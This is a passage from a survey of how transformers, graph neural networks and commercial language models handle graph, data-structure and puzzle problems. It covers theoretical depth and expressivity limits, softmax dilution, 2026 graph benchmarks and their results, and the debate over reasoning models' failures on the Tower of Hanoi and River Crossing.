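The number of layers needed grows with the logarithm of the path length because each layer joins routes found by the previous one, doubling their length. For example, in a row of nine nodes, A to I, the two ends are eight edges apart. The network starts with only the single edges, such as A–B and B–C. The first layer joins edges that meet, which gives A–C, C–E, E–G and G–I. The second layer joins those routes into A–E and E–I, and the third connects A to I. After L layers, the network can connect nodes up to $2^L$ edges apart, so ten layers are enough for a row of 1,024 edges.

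A GNN that sends messages only along edges would need 1,024 layers. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) shows that transformers can solve connectivity more efficiently than such GNNs. This result does not apply to every GNN, since FloydNet and Mohsenvand's pair layer can also join routes.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) gives a concrete size. For any depth d, there is a transformer with d layers that solves connectivity on every graph with at most

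$$n = 2^{(d-20)/2}$$

nodes. That is 1,024 nodes for 40 layers and about a billion for 80. Too little depth therefore cannot explain why a 40-layer model fails at connectivity on a graph of 64 nodes.

Depth-first search does not allow the same shortcut, because each choice depends on the nodes already visited. Computing its visiting order is P-complete, which means it is among the hardest polynomial-time problems to speed up with parallel computation. Mohsenvand used this to prove that no pair layer can compute the order on all graphs in a number of loops that grows only like a power of log n, unless every polynomial-time problem can be sped up to a similar degree by working in parallel.

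### What written steps add

After a transformer writes an intermediate token, it runs all its layers again with that token as part of the input. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), this raises the number of sequential computations it can perform from the depth of the network to T, the number of intermediate steps.

According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, what a transformer can compute depends on how many tokens it writes. With about log n tokens, it still cannot go beyond TC⁰. With a number proportional to n, it can solve only problems that take at most quadratic time. With a polynomial number, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time, including those solved by all thirty algorithms in CLRS-30. The last two results assume an idealised form of attention that shares its weight equally among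 the highest-scoring tokens.

In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer cannot store the tape, but it can record every symbol written and every move in the text it generates. Suppose the machine writes a and moves right, writes b and moves right, then writes c and moves left. It is now one cell to the right of where it started. It was last there at the second step, when it wrote b, so it now reads b. Attention can both add up the moves and look up the symbol last written in the current cell.

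Pause tokens do not have this effect, because the network writes nothing in them and never feeds a result back through them. The theorem concerns what a transformer could do with its written steps, and *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) cautions that this does not imply transformers can learn to use those steps well.

### Two graphs that message passing cannot tell apart

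GNNs have a different limit, which comes from symmetry. The Weisfeiler-Leman test, published in 1968, is a quick way to look for differences between two graphs. It gives every node the same colour, then repeatedly recolours each node based on its own colour and its neighbours' colours. If a colour ends up on more nodes in one graph than in the other, the graphs are different.

The test cannot distinguish a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles. Every node in both graphs has exactly two neighbours and starts with the same colour, so all the nodes receive the same new colour in every round. A message-passing GNN whose nodes start in identical states also cannot distinguish the graphs, because each node receives two identical messages, whatever the weights. Only the ring is a connected graph, so this GNN cannot decide whether a graph is connected, even with unlimited layers.

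A network that keeps a state for each pair of nodes solves this example in one round, because it can count the other nodes joined to both members of a neighbouring pair. The count is one in a triangle and zero in the ring. The corresponding test on pairs, the folklore two-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman test, recolours each pair (i, k) according to the colours of (i, j) and (j, k) for each other node j.

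Yu and colleagues proved that FloydNet can distinguish no more graphs than this test can. They assumed that a pair's starting state depends only on the features of the pair and its nodes, and that the order of the nodes never affects the result. They then tried FloydNet on BREC, a set of 400 pairs of graphs that the original test cannot separate. It separated 270 of them, the same ones as the pair test. Versions with states for triples and quadruples of nodes separated 380 and 399, but they need much more computation. On a graph with 64 nodes, each step from pairs to triples to quadruples multiplies the number of combinations that a layer processes by 64.

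CLRS-30 gives every node an index, and an LLM's prompt names each node. These labels break the symmetry, so the limits above do not apply directly. A network can use the labels to distinguish the ring from the triangles, but it then has to learn that its answer should not depend on how the nodes are numbered.

### Why soft attention blurs

Transformers also use softmax, so the dilution that affects FloydNet on larger inputs affects them too. If the right candidate beats n equally bad ones by a margin Δ at temperature T, it keeps at least half of the weight only when

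$$\frac{\Delta}{T} \ge \ln n$$

The required value is 2.7 for 15 competitors, 4.1 for 63 and 6.9 for 1,000.

Mohsenvand tested this rule with SET, a card game in which players look for three cards that match or differ in the right way. The network had to decide whether two cards on the table completed a set with a third in hand. Mohsenvand chose the weights by hand, so the network's mistakes could not come from training. With the temperature that worked best for 8 cards on the table, the network began to make mistakes at 48 cards. With a temperature that fell as the logarithm of the number of competing pairs rose, it made no mistakes on tables of up to 364 cards.

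A trained transformer cannot keep increasing its margin in this way. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved this for networks that read tokens from a finite vocabulary. Such a network has fixed weights, so its attention scores stay between some minimum and maximum, however long the input. If the gap between these limits is δ, no item can receive a weight larger than

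$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{\delta/T}$$

which tends to zero as n grows.

How soon this matters depends on δ. In Gemma 2B, reading about 4,000 tokens of code, the observed gap averaged 5.69 across attention heads, the units that each compute their own set of weights. At a temperature of 1, that limits the weight on any token to about

$$\frac{e^{5.69}}{4000} \approx 0.07$$

or 7%. But the head with the widest gap reached 14.78, and for that gap the bound rules nothing out until the input exceeds two million tokens. The theorem guarantees that attention will blur eventually, but does not show that blurring caused any particular failure on 64 items.

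Setting the temperature to zero after training does not reliably fix the problem. Veličković and colleagues point out that sharp attention needs large weights, which encourage overfitting and make the wrong item more likely to get the highest score. Mohsenvand's experiments on finding the highest-priority item separate errors in the learned scores from errors caused by soft calculation. A softmax network found the right item in 17.6% of sets of 4,096 items, and in only 36.3% when Mohsenvand set its temperature to zero, because its learned scores contained small errors. A network that compared the priorities directly but counted softly got 42% right. It got at least 99.96% with the same weights at zero temperature, so it had learned the right comparisons and the soft count had caused the errors. The cold pair layer therefore needs both exact comparisons and exact counts.

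### Which yes-or-no questions a pair layer can decide

Even with exact counting, there is still a limit to what can be learned from pairs of items. Mohsenvand located that limit for *constraint problems*, which ask whether variables can take values that satisfy every constraint in a list. In two-colouring, for example, each node gets one of two colours, and neighbours must differ.

A triangle with nodes x, y and z cannot be coloured with two colours so that neighbours differ. Both x and z must differ from y, so they must be the same colour, but they are also neighbours, so they must differ. Checking the pair x and z through the third node, y, exposes this contradiction. A problem has *bounded width* if checking small groups of variables always exposes a contradiction when there is one. A theorem by Barto shows that for these problems, checking pairs through a third variable is enough.

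Mohsenvand's theorem covers problems whose constraints each involve two variables. A pair layer that receives no information about positions can decide such a problem at every size if and only if the problem has bounded width. The proof that bounded width is enough constructs a layer that records which combinations of values it has ruled out for each pair and rules out more in each loop. For constraints on three or more variables, the theorem holds if each constraint also has its own token.

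The layer cannot determine in general whether a list of parity equations has a solution. Each equation states whether the sum of three variables is odd or even, and a long list may have no solution even though every small group of its equations does. Atserias, Bulatov and Dawar had earlier constructed pairs of such lists, one solvable and one not, that no procedure that refines pairs can tell apart. The layer therefore cannot distinguish them whatever its weights, although a computer can solve parity equations quickly by Gaussian elimination.

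The experiments matched the theorem. Mohsenvand trained the layer on two-colouring with up to 32 variables and on 2-SAT with up to 16. In 2-SAT, each constraint requires at least one of two statements to be true. Across three training runs on each problem, the layer made one mistake at 500 variables. It gave the same answer for solvable and unsolvable lists of parity equations.

### Learning an algorithm exactly

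All these theorems concern whether suitable weights exist. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues, 2026) proves that training can find them, under strict conditions. The result covers any algorithm in which each node repeatedly exchanges messages with its neighbours and updates its own memory. The paper works out the details for breadth-first search, depth-first search, Bellman-Ford and message flooding, which spreads a message through a graph.

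They write a node's part of the algorithm as a list of instructions on bits, train many small networks on those instructions rather than on graphs, and average the networks' outputs. The GNN then applies this average at every node, rounds the results to 0 or 1, and repeats. Rounding keeps small errors from building up. The whole run is then correct with a probability that can be made as close to 1 as desired.

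The proof assumes infinitely wide networks, a limit on the number of neighbours per node, and a fixed number of bits for each stored value. Three of the four algorithms also need a unique number for each node, so with 10 bits they can handle at most 1,023 nodes. Even very small settings may require averaging thousands of networks, so the experiments covered only message flooding, mostly on trees of seven nodes. Accuracy there reached 100% once the average included enough networks.

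The training data also contain the algorithm itself, broken into instructions. The theorem therefore shows that a GNN can learn to execute a given procedure perfectly. It does not cover discovering a procedure from inputs and answers, which Mohsenvand's networks must do.

### Solutions that training misses

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied a case where a solution exists but training does not find it. They trained two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 nodes. The networks were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind but failed on nearly every graph made of two separate chains of ten nodes.

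Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve connectivity when no two connected nodes are more than $3^L$ edges apart. The reach triples with each layer because the layer multiplies three copies of its state, whereas the example above joined two routes. With non-negative weights, the transformer cannot reach further than $3^L$ edges. Two layers can therefore reach nine edges, the length of a ten-node chain, so depth was not the obstacle.

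The networks had instead learned a shortcut, treating two nodes as probably connected if both have many edges. Ye and colleagues proved that the training data determine which of the two solutions a network learns. Training on graphs that the network can solve with the algorithm moves the weights towards the algorithm, while training on graphs that it cannot solve this way moves them towards the shortcut. When they removed the second kind of graph from the training data, both the simplified and the standard transformers learned the algorithm.

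Training may fail to find any solution to a problem that offers no shortcut. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to tell whether two nodes were connected in a graph that was either one ring of 2n nodes or two rings of n. Any n − 1 edges look the same in both cases, so a network gets no information about the answer until it combines at least n edges. A model with 10 million weights failed to learn the task at n = 7, even after 100,000 training steps with 512 new graphs each.

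For a version with three rings, there is a proof that, under some technical assumptions, training from random weights fails as n grows. Letting the network write intermediate tokens does not help if nobody teaches it what to write, although those tokens greatly increase what it could compute. The proof does not cover LLMs that begin with pretrained weights and may have seen many written-out searches. Teaching the network useful intermediate steps does help. With a format in which each new state builds on the last, models trained on 10-digit additions could add 18-digit numbers.

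Pair layers can also learn a weaker rule than the best one they can represent. On 2-SAT, Mohsenvand's layer learned to double its reach only when training allowed it few loops. When it had more loops than it needed, it learned a rule that found contradictions up to about 24 to 31 steps deep and missed longer ones.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) looked for the procedures that small trained transformers had learned. They translated each network into a program and removed every part that made little difference to its output. Networks that worked on longer inputs than those in training often reduced to short, readable programs, such as one that counts brackets. The method found no such program for networks that failed on longer inputs. Those networks may have relied on something other than a simple algorithm,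 or the method may have missed one.

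## Ready-made language models on graph and data-structure problems

The networks in those experiments were small, and researchers controlled their training data. Researchers can only test a commercial model as it is, by giving it problems, and most such tests use graphs.

### The first tests

NLGraph (2023) asks eight kinds of question about graphs of 5 to 35 nodes, from connectivity to maximum flow (the most that can pass through a network from one point to another). It is now nearly solved. *GTA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 99.0% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025. GraphQA, whose small random graphs Sanford and colleagues used to train transformers, began as a prompting study by Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi. They described the same graphs in text in several ways and found that the choice of description changed the scores. MAGMA (2024) covers five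 classical algorithms and scores the intermediate steps.

*GraphArena* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested ten LLMs on 10,000 problems based on real networks, such as airline routes and research collaborations. The models had to name the nodes in their answers, because a number alone can be right by luck. In one problem, the largest group of researchers who had all worked with one another had four members. Llama3-8b named four researchers, but they had not all worked with one another. On four tasks with fast algorithms, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 82.2% of small problems and 58.7% of large ones (up to 50 nodes). On six NP-complete tasks, it solved 47.8% of small problems and 7.2% of large ones.

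Tang and colleagues also trained three GNNs. The best, a GIN, scored lower than Claude in three of these four groups but higher on large NP-complete problems, where it reached 25.8%. However, the GNNs only had to predict the value of the answer, so a lucky guess counted as correct.

### Four tests from 2026

GT Bench, which Xu and colleagues released in September 2026, has 24 graph problems. Twenty of them use both sparse and dense graphs, and four use trees. Every instance comes in four text formats, for a total of 105,600 examples. Xu and colleagues tested eight models on 10,000 of these examples each, without letting them run code.

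GraphGym, an August 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, combines up to four problems into one task. An LLM wrote its 202 tasks and the programs that compute the right answers. About 20% of those programs had errors at first, so people tested each one and sent the faulty ones back to the LLM to fix.

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) built GrAlgoBench, presented in *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems*, from nine problems on 2,700 graphs from real networks. They collected several answers to each question and report how often the most common answer was right and how often at least one answer was right.

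*Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on data structures, the ways programs organise their data. One example is a queue, which releases items in the order they arrived. The model receives the rules and a series of operations, such as adding 49, adding 85 and removing the front item, and must state what the queue then contains. The test, DSR-Bench, has 4,140 data-structure problems, scored by exact match with the correct answer.

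| Test | Problems | Size | Strongest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GT Bench | 24 graph problems in four formats | 6 to 60 nodes | o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 |
| GraphGym | 202 graph tasks, most of them combinations | 10 to 10,000 nodes | o4-mini, Gemma 4, Nemotron 3 |
| GrAlgoBench | 9 graph problems | 8 to 160 nodes | Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini |
| DSR-Bench | 35 operations on 20 data structures | 5 to 30 items or operations | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini |

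The commercial models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025. The best models of late 2026 would probably score higher, since GPT-6 Astra answered CLRS questions almost perfectly.

### Why an NP-complete problem can be easier

On dense graphs, the eight models in GT Bench averaged 83% on Hamiltonian circuits, which are round trips that visit every node exactly once, and 17% on minimum spanning trees. Yet deciding whether a graph has a Hamiltonian circuit is NP-complete, while a short greedy algorithm can find a minimum spanning tree.

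The most likely reason is that the two problems require different kinds of answers. A dense random graph almost always has a Hamiltonian circuit, so a model can usually be right by answering yes. The answer to the spanning-tree problem is the total length of many edges, and one wrong edge usually changes the total.

The number of steps may also explain a pattern in GrAlgoBench. Zhang and colleagues divide its problems into enumeration (such as finding the triangle whose nodes have the greatest total weight), exploration (such as counting the nodes within k steps of a given node) and "intuition", their term for greedy algorithms (such as those for spanning trees). Nearly all models did best on enumeration and worst on intuition. On graphs of 81 to 120 nodes, GPT-5-mini's most common answer was right for half of the triangle problems and none of the spanning-tree problems.

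Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models struggle with intuition, but occasional errors on individual edges could explain low scores on the spanning tree problem without any weakness in greedy reasoning. A spanning tree on 100 nodes has 99 edges, so if a model got each edge right 99% of the time and its errors were independent, only about 37% of its trees would be entirely right.

### Larger graphs and longer prompts

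Scores fall steeply as graphs grow. In GraphGym, models that reasoned in words averaged 66.7% on 10-node graphs, 38.8% on 100-node graphs and 10.4% on 10,000-node graphs. The best-scoring model in this mode, o4-mini, fell from 83.5% to 20.2% over the same range.

On GrAlgoBench, the strongest models' accuracy starts to fall only on larger graphs. The most common answer from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, a large open reasoning model, was right for 97% of problems with 31 to 50 nodes and 58% of those with 81 to 120. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 45% right at 81 to 120 nodes and 36% at 121 to 160.

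A larger graph requires both more computation and a longer prompt. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues kept the graphs at 80 nodes and 200 edges and lengthened only the nodes' names, which made the prompts longer without making the graph problem harder. As the prompts grew from about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, the share of triangle problems that DeepSeek-R1 solved in at least one attempt fell from 100% to 22%. The share for GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 68% to 10%.

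This is good evidence that length alone can cause failure, though the longest names were extreme. A list of 200 edges mentions nodes 400 times, so each name in a 64,000-token prompt takes well over 100 tokens. A model that repeats these names in its reasoning also has to write much more.

Zhang and colleagues had o3-mini label the errors in failed answers, and three postgraduate students checked a sample of the labels. Qwen3-32B rarely chose an unsuitable algorithm. On exploration problems, such choices made up 5.5% of its errors, while mistakes in carrying out the algorithm made up 35.3% and mistakes in remembering the graph more than 21%. Another 37.7% were redundant steps, which lengthen an answer but don't necessarily make it wrong. Execution mistakes therefore make up more than 35.3% of the errors that could change the answer.

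### Where reasoning models spend their tokens

Reasoning models often continue writing after they have found the answer. Zhang and colleagues measured this with the ratio

$$\zeta = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\hat{T}_i}{T_i}$$

where N is the number of responses that contain the correct answer, $T_i$ is the length of response i in tokens, and $\hat{T}_i$ is the number of tokens up to the point where the correct answer first appears. If a model reaches the answer after 9,000 of 10,000 tokens, the ratio for that response is 0.9.

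For QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, the average was above 0.88 on every graph task Zhang and colleagues examined, so it wasted little text after reaching the answer. It spent much more text checking its earlier work. An LLM judge classified each check as effective if it correctly identified an earlier mistake. On most tasks, fewer than 30% of the checks were effective, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that ineffective checking is the main cause of overthinking.

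That conclusion goes too far. A check on a correct step has no mistake to find, so this measure counts it as ineffective even if the check is sound. If only a tenth of the steps a model checked were wrong, a perfect checker would score 10%. The result shows that most checks corrected nothing, but it doesn't show that the model could safely skip them. Removing some of the checks and measuring the change in accuracy would test whether it could.

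### One graph in two formats

Xu and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4o-mini's answer changed with the format of the prompt. The question was whether a path joins nodes 14 and 3 in a graph with 17 nodes and 17 edges. One does, through nodes 4 and 8. The model answered wrongly when the prompt used a separate sentence for each edge, and correctly when it used an *adjacency list*, in which each node has a line with all its neighbours.

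| Edge on the path | Position among the 17 sentences | Line in the adjacency list |
|---|---|---|
| 14 to 4 | 12th | Vertex 14: 4 |
| 4 to 8 | 17th | Vertex 4: 14, 8 |
| 8 to 3 | 14th | Vertex 8: 3, 4 |

With the sentences, GPT-4o-mini copied out all 17 edges correctly and listed node 3's two neighbours, 1 and 8. It followed the route through node 1 to 12, 10, 13, 2, 7, 15, 5, 9 and back to 12. It then answered that no path existed, without trying node 8. With the adjacency list, it started from node 14 and found the path in three steps.

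The two prompts contain the same information, but the adjacency list arranges it more usefully for a search, which needs all the neighbours of one node at each step. The adjacency list puts these neighbours on one line, while in the list of sentences they can be anywhere, so the model has to look through every edge.

A third format, the *adjacency matrix*, has a row of zeros and ones for each node. The row for node 4 would be

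$$0\;0\;0\;0\;0\;0\;0\;1\;0\;0\;0\;0\;0\;1\;0\;0\;0$$

The neighbours are again together, but the model has to work out that the ones are in positions 8 and 14.

On connectivity in sparse graphs, the eight models averaged 89.1% with adjacency lists, 87.3% with sentences and 60.5% with matrices. These averages suggest that the example above overstates the advantage of adjacency lists over sentences, since a single pair of answers can differ by chance. The matrix score is plausibly low because the models have to count positions.

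### When the format matters

On dense graphs, the matrix format had the highest average on 13 of the 20 problems, perhaps because a list of sentences becomes very long when a graph with 40 nodes can have up to 780 edges.

In tests by Xu and colleagues, adjacency lists had the highest average on 8 of the 20 sparse-graph problems and sentences on 5, which does not support their recommendation of sentences for sparse graphs. The fourth format, structured text with keywords and indentation, was best on all three tree problems for which they report averages.

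The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each model. The easy problems are mostly on sparse graphs and trees, and the hard ones mostly on dense graphs.

| Model | Sentences | Structured text | Matrix | Adjacency list | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.0 | 27.4 | 29.4 | 28.5 | 38.1 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.2 | 33.4 | 37.8 | 40.7 | 44.2 | 27.5 |
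| Phi-4 | 43.7 | 44.9 | 38.8 | 42.7 | 53.5 | 33.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.9 | 41.1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 30.4 |
| GPT-4o | 45.5 | 43.7 | 45.3 | 47.6 | 60.5 | 28.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 63.1 | 63.1 | 62.1 | 71.3 | 85.6 | 38.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.9 | 80.6 | 82.5 | 80.9 | 96.3 | 64.1 |
| o3-mini | 87.4 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 90.2 | 98.7 | 75.1 |

The difference between a model's best and worst format ranges from 1.9 points for DeepSeek-R1 to 9.2 for QwQ-32B. The difference is small for the weakest model, which fails most problems in any format, and for the two strongest. Xu and colleagues tested each model only once in each format, so the smallest differences may be noise.

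GPT-4o scored lower when given all four formats together (40.3%) than when given adjacency lists alone (47.6%). Choosing a format for each problem worked better. When Xu and colleagues trained a second copy of Phi-4 to choose the format, the original Phi-4's score rose from 53.5% to 63.8% on easy problems and from 33.0% to 38.4% on hard ones.

Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found similar scores with edge lists, adjacency lists, Markdown tables and numbered nodes, and concluded that performance is largely independent of format. Some of the disagreement may come from the matrix format, which was not among these four. Excluding it shrinks the range of DeepSeek-R1's scores across formats in GT Bench from 1.9 points to 0.3. But QwQ-32B still scores 8.2 points higher with adjacency lists than with sentences, so the matrix cannot account for all of the disagreement.

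Tang and colleagues' earlier results also show a large effect of graph format. On larger shortest-path problems, GPT-4o got 77.4% with adjacency lists, 72.0% with edge lists and 44.8% with matrices. On small travelling-salesman problems, edge lists gave 52.2% and adjacency lists 28.8%. Those graphs have an edge between every pair of nodes, so an adjacency list gives every distance twice. Format matters for some models and problems, but no single format is best for all of them, and the effect on the strongest reasoning models is small.

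### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

GraphGym's tasks build on 40 classical graph problems and 60 problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. On classical tasks with 10-node graphs, the strongest models reached 97.8%. On LeetCode tasks of the same size, they scored between 72.5% and 85.0%.

Ready-made library functions could explain this gap when models write programs, but there is also a gap when models reason in words and cannot call a library. Two models that scored 50.4% and 53.4% on classical tasks scored 28.7% and 38.8% on LeetCode tasks. Familiarity with the classical algorithms may help here too, but the LeetCode problems may also be harder.

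DSR-Bench shows large differences even between structures with similar purposes. A priority queue releases the item with the highest priority first. A binary search tree keeps smaller values to the left and larger ones to the right, and a red-black tree is a binary search tree that rebalances itself using colour rules. The two rarer structures in the table are the K-D heap, which arranges points with several coordinates, and the directed acyclic word graph, which stores words compactly by merging shared parts.

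| Structure | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | 100% | 100% | 98% | 55% |
| Priority queue | 52% | 51% | 65% | 25% |
| Binary search tree | 100% | 97% | 73% | 59% |
| Red-black tree | 76% | 49% | 62% | 12% |
| K-D heap | 10% | 10% | 11% | 4% |
| Directed acyclic word graph | 34% | 23% | 14% | 5% |
| Overall | 79% | 71% | 63% | 31% |

These problems have at most 30 items or operations, so size cannot explain the differences. On a harder subset, GPT-5 had the best overall score, 46%, but its scores ranged from 98% on B+ trees, which databases use, to 0% on K-D heaps and word graphs.

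He and colleagues tested o4-mini on a K-D heap with two different rules for breaking ties. When they switched from comparing coordinates in order to comparing distances from the origin, its score fell by more than 40 percentage points. The second rule needs more arithmetic, which may explain part of the drop, but they also observed that o4-mini kept using the first rule after they had told it to use the second. It seems to have relied on the more familiar convention.

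Results differ on how much everyday language lowers scores. When He et al. described the queue as a line of children at an ice-cream truck, scores fell, even for reasoning models. In GraphGym, replacing graph terms with a real-world scenario lowered scores by only 1.7 to 3.5 percentage points on average.

One likely reason is that some of He and colleagues' stories reworded the data as well as the question, so that one connection might read "A tunnel links A and B" and another might mention couriers who often travel between the two. Models that wrote programs for these stories often looked for one fixed wording and missed connections that were worded differently. GraphGym's scenarios mainly disguise the question, so a script can still read the graph. This explanation fits Mohsenvand's results on family stories, where extracting the relations was harder than reasoning about them.

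Training a model on some graph problems does not necessarily help it with others. GraphWiz, a version of Llama 2 trained on graph problems, solved at most 1.2% of GraphArena's small problems. On GT Bench's easy problems it scored 32.5%, only slightly above the 30.2% of the model without that training. In GraphGym it improved on classical tasks but not on those from LeetCode.

### Letting a program read the graph

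Wang and colleagues also had models write programs, which a computer then ran. In one version, the prompt contained the whole graph. In the other, it gave only the location of a file, and the program had to load the graph from there. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across six model families:

| Method | 10 nodes | 100 nodes | 1,000 nodes | 10,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
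| Reasoning in words | 66.7 | 38.8 | 19.8 | 10.4 |
| Program, graph in the prompt | 77.9 | 52.3 | 23.1 | 14.2 |
| Program, graph in a file | 77.7 | 74.3 | 71.4 | 46.3 |

Using a file raised the average score across individual models from 39.0% to 63.1%. Even with a file, scores were lower at 10,000 nodes, mainly because programs ran out of time or memory.

For the 39.0% figure, Wang and colleagues tested the part of the program that solves the problem separately from the part that extracts the graph, so the 24-point gain does not come from avoiding mistakes in copying the graph. The long prompt must have made the models worse at writing the solution itself. When the program also had to extract the graph correctly, the average fell to 24.5%.

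Code helped even more on some of GrAlgoBench's standard problems. With code, GPT-5-mini's most common answer was right for every spanning-tree problem with 81 to 160 nodes, compared with none when it worked in words.

The benefit of writing a program depends on having a computer run it, as in the experiments of Tong, Feng and colleagues. In DSR-Bench, asking six models to write code and work through it themselves changed their average scores by at most 3 percentage points. Running the code on a computer raised the scores by 2 to 55 points, but the programs still did poorly on word graphs and on graphs described in everyday language.

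Wang and colleagues also compared LLMs with four kinds of GNN on 70 tasks whose answer is a single value, training the GNNs separately for each task. LLMs averaged 61.1% when they wrote programs and 39.3% when they reasoned in words, compared with 45.5% for the GNNs. This ranking may not hold for the best LLMs, because the averages include much weaker ones. The GNNs were general-purpose networks that learned from answers, so the result does not show how neural algorithmic reasoners such as FloydNet would compare.

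## Long puzzle solutions and the dispute over their failure

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models solve small puzzles but fail almost completely on larger ones, and took this as a sign of a basic limit on the models' reasoning. Critics replied that the tests measured something else, such as how much text a model can or will write. The dispute centred on the Tower of Hanoi, which has a simple rule and a very long solution.

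### Four puzzles of adjustable size

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used the four puzzles that Mannem and colleagues later gave to small transformers. In Checker Jumping, red checkers move only right and blue ones only left. A checker can slide into the empty cell or jump over one checker of the other colour to reach it. With one checker of each colour, the solution takes three moves: red slides, blue jumps over it, and red slides again. In River Crossing, each actor has an agent, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat holds two people when there are up to three pairs, and three people when there are more.

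| Puzzle | Size N | Moves in the shortest solution | Where reasoning models collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks | $2^N - 1$ | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Checkers of each colour | $(N+1)^2 - 1$ | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Pairs | 11 for three pairs | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Blocks | Roughly proportional to N | By 30 blocks |

The main experiments compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. These models could write up to 64,000 tokens and answered each puzzle 25 times. They had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. One illegal move made the whole answer wrong, but a solution did not have to be the shortest possible.

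Shojaee and colleagues describe three regimes. On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles the reasoning models did better, and on large ones both kinds scored zero.

The models' reasoning grew longer as the puzzles grew larger, until accuracy was close to collapse. It then became shorter, even though most answers were far below the token limit. This drop was steepest for o3-mini and milder for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues interpret it as a limit on how far these reasoning models can use extra computation.

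### Output limits and early errors

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment drafted mostly by Claude Opus, argued that models fail on long solutions because they reach their output token limit or cut their answers short. A Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves. At about ten tokens per move, it would take roughly 328,000 tokens, five times the limit. In a replication posted on Twitter, one answer broke off with "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

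However, a solution for 8 disks needs only about 2,550 tokens. An earlier version of the comment assumed models rewrite the whole list after every move, which put the limit at 6 or 7 disks, close to the observed collapse. After readers objected, Lawsen dropped that assumption, which raised the limit to 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen then argued that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write.

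Shojaee and colleagues replied that the errors come too early to be caused by an output limit. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, and with 10 disks, within about the first 100 of 1,023. They also removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from the results. Cutting the list of moves short would not explain a wrong move at move 40, so their reply rebuts the output-limit explanation at 8 disks.

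It is weaker as evidence that the models failed to reason, because random slips also tend to produce early errors. If the first error comes at move 40 on average, the model slips about once in 40 moves, and its chance of getting through 255 moves is only

$$0.975^{255} \approx 0.002$$

Yet at the same rate, Claude would have only a 46% chance of solving the 5-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, and it solved that puzzle almost every time. The models must therefore have made more errors per move on the larger puzzle. Lawsen notes that models facing large puzzles often skip the intermediate positions and go straight to the final list, which may explain this.

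Shojaee and colleagues also point out that Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10. The first 1,023 moves of the shortest 12-disk solution are the same as the 10-disk solution, so the difference must come from chance or from how the model responds to a larger puzzle.

To test the role of chance, they ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, so that it always chose the most probable token. Its accuracy still collapsed at 8 disks, where it had solved 18.2% of puzzles with ordinary sampling. This rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause, but the model could still be making mistakes in execution, since the most probable token can be wrong.

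### River crossings with no solution

River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. Shojaee and colleagues originally included these unsolvable puzzles and counted every answer as a failure. They have since removed them but maintain that their conclusion stands, because most models already failed with three pairs, often by the fourth of the 11 moves required.

In July 2025, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro and only solvable puzzles, ten times each. For N pairs and a boat for k people, a solution exists if

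$$k \ge 4 \quad \text{or} \quad N \le 2k - 1$$

Gemini had little trouble when the boat held two or four people, even with 100 pairs. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that held three people, where few sequences of moves work.

Solving the puzzle for 100 pairs takes almost no planning when the boat holds four. Two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, repeatedly, without any actor leaving their agent, and everyone is across after 197 crossings. The results with a boat for two matter more, because Shojaee and colleagues used that boat for three pairs. The early collapse they found therefore seems to be a weakness of the models they tested, not of all reasoning models of the time.

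### Asking for a program

Lawsen also asked several models for a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable success rate.

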